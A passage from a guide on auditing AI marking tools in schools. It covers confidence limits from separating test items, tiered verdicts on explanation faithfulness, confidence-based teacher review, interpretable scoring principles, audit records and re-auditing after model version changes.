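Suppose the model passes all 60 separating items. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails 2% of the time would often get through 60 items without a failure. The highest rate that remains believable at 95% confidence is the rate *p* at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> = 4.9%

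A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of items, which gives a limit of 5% for 60 items. The full formula also works for other confidence levels (*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*). At 99%, the limit is 7.4%.

After ten items without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the auditor needs 299 items without a failure. One failure in 60 items raises the limit from 4.9% to nearly 8%. If a school leaves 5,000 scripts unchecked, a 5% failure rate would affect 250 of them.

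The calculation treats the items as a random sample of the work the model will be given. The limit therefore describes how often the model departs from the claimed procedure's predictions on items like those tested. Sixty two-digit subtractions don't test fractions, and 60 repetitions of one sum measure only how consistent the model is on that sum. The limit also doesn't rule out a rival procedure that gives the same answers on every item.

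### The verdicts

A single verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" would hide which checks the auditor ran. The wording should match the evidence.

| Verdict | Checks required | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reads well | Experts find the explanation correct, clear and suitable for the pupil | The comment is good teaching. Nothing follows about how the model produced it |
| Predicts the model's answers | Separating items, with predictions written down beforehand | On items of this kind, the model behaves as the claimed procedure would, within a stated failure rate |
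| Responds to the right features | Altered pupil work, cue tests and, for a diagnosis, real pupils' next answers | The mark or diagnosis depends on the features named, and the irrelevant features tested have little effect |
| Uses the written reasoning | Edits to the raw trace, compared with harmless edits | On the cases tested, the answer depends on the steps that the auditor changed |
| Supported by internal evidence | The tests of behaviour, plus changes to the same model's activations, compared with scrambled changes | On prompts like these, the information named in the explanation affects the answer as described |

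A verdict applies to a specific claim about one kind of task, not to the model as a whole. Tests might show that a tool responds to the right features in subtraction, but only that its comments on essays read well. The rows also don't have to be met in order, because internal evidence can support a model's diagnosis even when the model gives no trace. Schools that use commercial tools will rarely get beyond behavioural tests.

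The auditor rejects a claim if the model misses more items than the plan allowed, however good the explanation sounds. If the results fit both the claim and a plausible rival claim, the verdict is undecided.

For the subtraction example, a good verdict might be: "In all 60 cases we tested, this version of the model correctly changed its diagnosis when the pupil's answers changed. We did not test sums with zeros or look inside the model." This is less impressive than saying the model understands subtraction errors, but a teacher can use it to decide which diagnoses to trust.

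The verdict needs to define "faithful". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different criteria for faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. The criteria can differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, how they score each comparison and how they combine the scores. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same tool, and readers could not tell why unless both described their tests.

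### Matching the audit to the use

For practice exercises, a model's comments may only need to read well if they explain a topic, but they should meet a higher standard if they diagnose an error. A few separating items for each common error would catch the worst stock comments, and pupils can still ask a teacher when the advice doesn't help.

When people review only some of the marks, the audit has to concentrate on the rest. Many systems use the model's confidence to decide which marks people review. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, found that their models gave confidence scores near 0.99 even to wrong marks. They rescaled the scores so that marks with 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time, then sent marks below a confidence threshold to a teacher. Depending on the set of answers, the system could mark 35% to 65% of them automatically while agreeing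 well with human markers (a weighted kappa of at least 0.80).

The confidence threshold doesn't transfer from one model to another. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) reports that confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale, so a threshold of 0.5 might send almost no answers to a teacher. Some earlier systems described in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) used a set of development answers to choose a threshold that would keep the error rate within a limit.

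*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* proposes a different way to fill the review queue. After the first round of marking, a model compares answers in small random groups and flags cases where similar reasoning received different marks, or where the comment doesn't fit the marking scheme. The instructor sees the most serious cases first. This is sensible, but the study didn't test the queue, only the marks.

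Neither method is likely to catch a shortcut that the model applies confidently and consistently. If the model always gives extra marks for length, similar long answers will get similar marks and nothing will look odd. Teachers should therefore also mark a random sample of the unflagged scripts without seeing the model's marks. If the model made no serious error on 60 such scripts, the limit of about 5% applies to the unflagged scripts as a whole.

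Using a model to give marks that decide students' results requires the most evidence. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* found that the best systems matched the human mark exactly on only 22% of answers, averaged across the seven questions. It concludes that a model should never be the sole authority for final grades when the stakes are high. An exact match is a harsh standard for questions with partial credit, and human markers would not always meet it. Even so, a school would need evidence that the tool responds to the right features of students' answers on every type of question in the exam. A person should also make the final decision, with enough time to disagree with the model.

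### Four principles for interpretable scoring

A school could also choose a system that is easier to audit. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments*, propose four principles for automated scoring:

- Faithfulness: the explanation accurately reflects the computation that produced the score.
- Groundedness: the features that the system starts from are identifiable parts of the pupil's work and the task, in terms a person can understand.
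- Traceability: the scoring consists of separate, well-defined steps with clear inputs.
- Interchangeability: a person can carry out any step in place of the system and substitute their own result.

They built a system called AnalyticScore to show how this could work. One of its questions asks how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons. A language model first lists 15 statements common in pupils' answers. A model then decides whether each new answer contains each statement fully, partly or not at all. A simple formula adds up a weight for each decision and converts the total into a score. If a teacher thinks the model missed a statement, they can correct that one decision and see the new score.

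This design loses some accuracy. On ten questions, its agreement with human scores averaged 0.72 (weighted kappa), compared with 0.78 for the best less transparent model and 0.88 between human markers. It also solves only part of the original problem. People can inspect the formula, but a language model still decides whether an answer contains a statement, and nobody can see how. However, a teacher can check such a small decision against the pupil's words in seconds.

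Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations a language model writes on request help to predict what models will do, so Kim and colleagues are too sweeping when they treat such explanations as a clear example of unfaithfulness. But a school can't assume that any particular explanation is faithful, and the four principles give it something specific to ask a supplier for. Following the principles does not by itself make the scores valid, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because a transparent formula can still reward the wrong statements.

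### What to record

The four principles are a useful guide to the audit report as well. A reader should be able to trace each conclusion to particular items, see which parts of the pupils' work it depends on, and repeat any step with a different person. For that, the report needs at least:

- the exact model version, its settings, the date, and whether the auditor saw the raw trace or a summary;
- the full prompts and marking scheme;
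- the claimed procedure, its rivals, and the predictions made beforehand;
- the items, how the auditor chose them, and how often the model answered each one;
- who rated the explanations, what they could see, and their agreement before discussion;
- unresolved disagreements and every failure, including files that did not load and answers left out of the analysis.

The prompt belongs on the list because its wording can change the results. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, a more generous instruction about partial credit reduced the average error in Gemini 3.1 Pro's exam totals from 12.66 to 8.00 points. But the correlation with human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, so the marks were closer on average but a worse guide to which students had done better. Even with the prompt listed, reporting only the error or only the correlation would mislead, although with only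 28 students the drop in correlation could be partly chance.

Consistency between runs cannot replace the other evidence. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models score 996 science answers three times each. Each model's scores were highly consistent across runs. But with a threshold of 3 out of 4 for a correct answer, GPT recognised 69% of the correct answers and Alibaba's Qianwen only 50%. A school that switched from GPT to Qianwen and kept the threshold would fail many more correct answers.

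If a program or another model scored the audit, the report should also state its version. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) gives similar advice for programs that check answers during training, and adds that reports should list the known ways these programs fail. The auditor can publish a few items as examples and keep the rest private.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit applies to one version of a model, and versions change quickly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. All five of the study's changes from an older model to a newer one made the scoring harsher or more lenient. The largest shift was 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national exam. One model became unavailable partway through the study.

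The direction of such a change is hard to predict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer models are harsher and found that it did not hold. The average score can also hide large changes. The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the research proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

Running the old version of a model several times doesn't show whether a new version will give different verdicts. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), language models reviewed research papers, and the share they accepted fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Repeating the reviews with the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. Reviewing research differs from marking schoolwork, but essay marks also shifted in Sunkavalli's results.

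Sunkavalli recommends using a fixed version of the model where possible and regularly rescoring the same set of essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest shift needed about 100. A school could afford to run this check every term, and it is worth running even if the supplier announces no change, because some model names can point to a new version without notice.

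Scoring old essays again shows whether the marks have changed, but a new version of the model could give the same average mark by a different method. The fixed set should therefore include separating items, such as the padded and altered proofs about odd numbers. The auditor has to repeat the full audit if the results on those items change, or after a new prompt, a new type of question or any further training. Raikote and colleagues' system learns from teachers' corrections after each round of marking, which may improve its marks but also produces an unaudited model each time.
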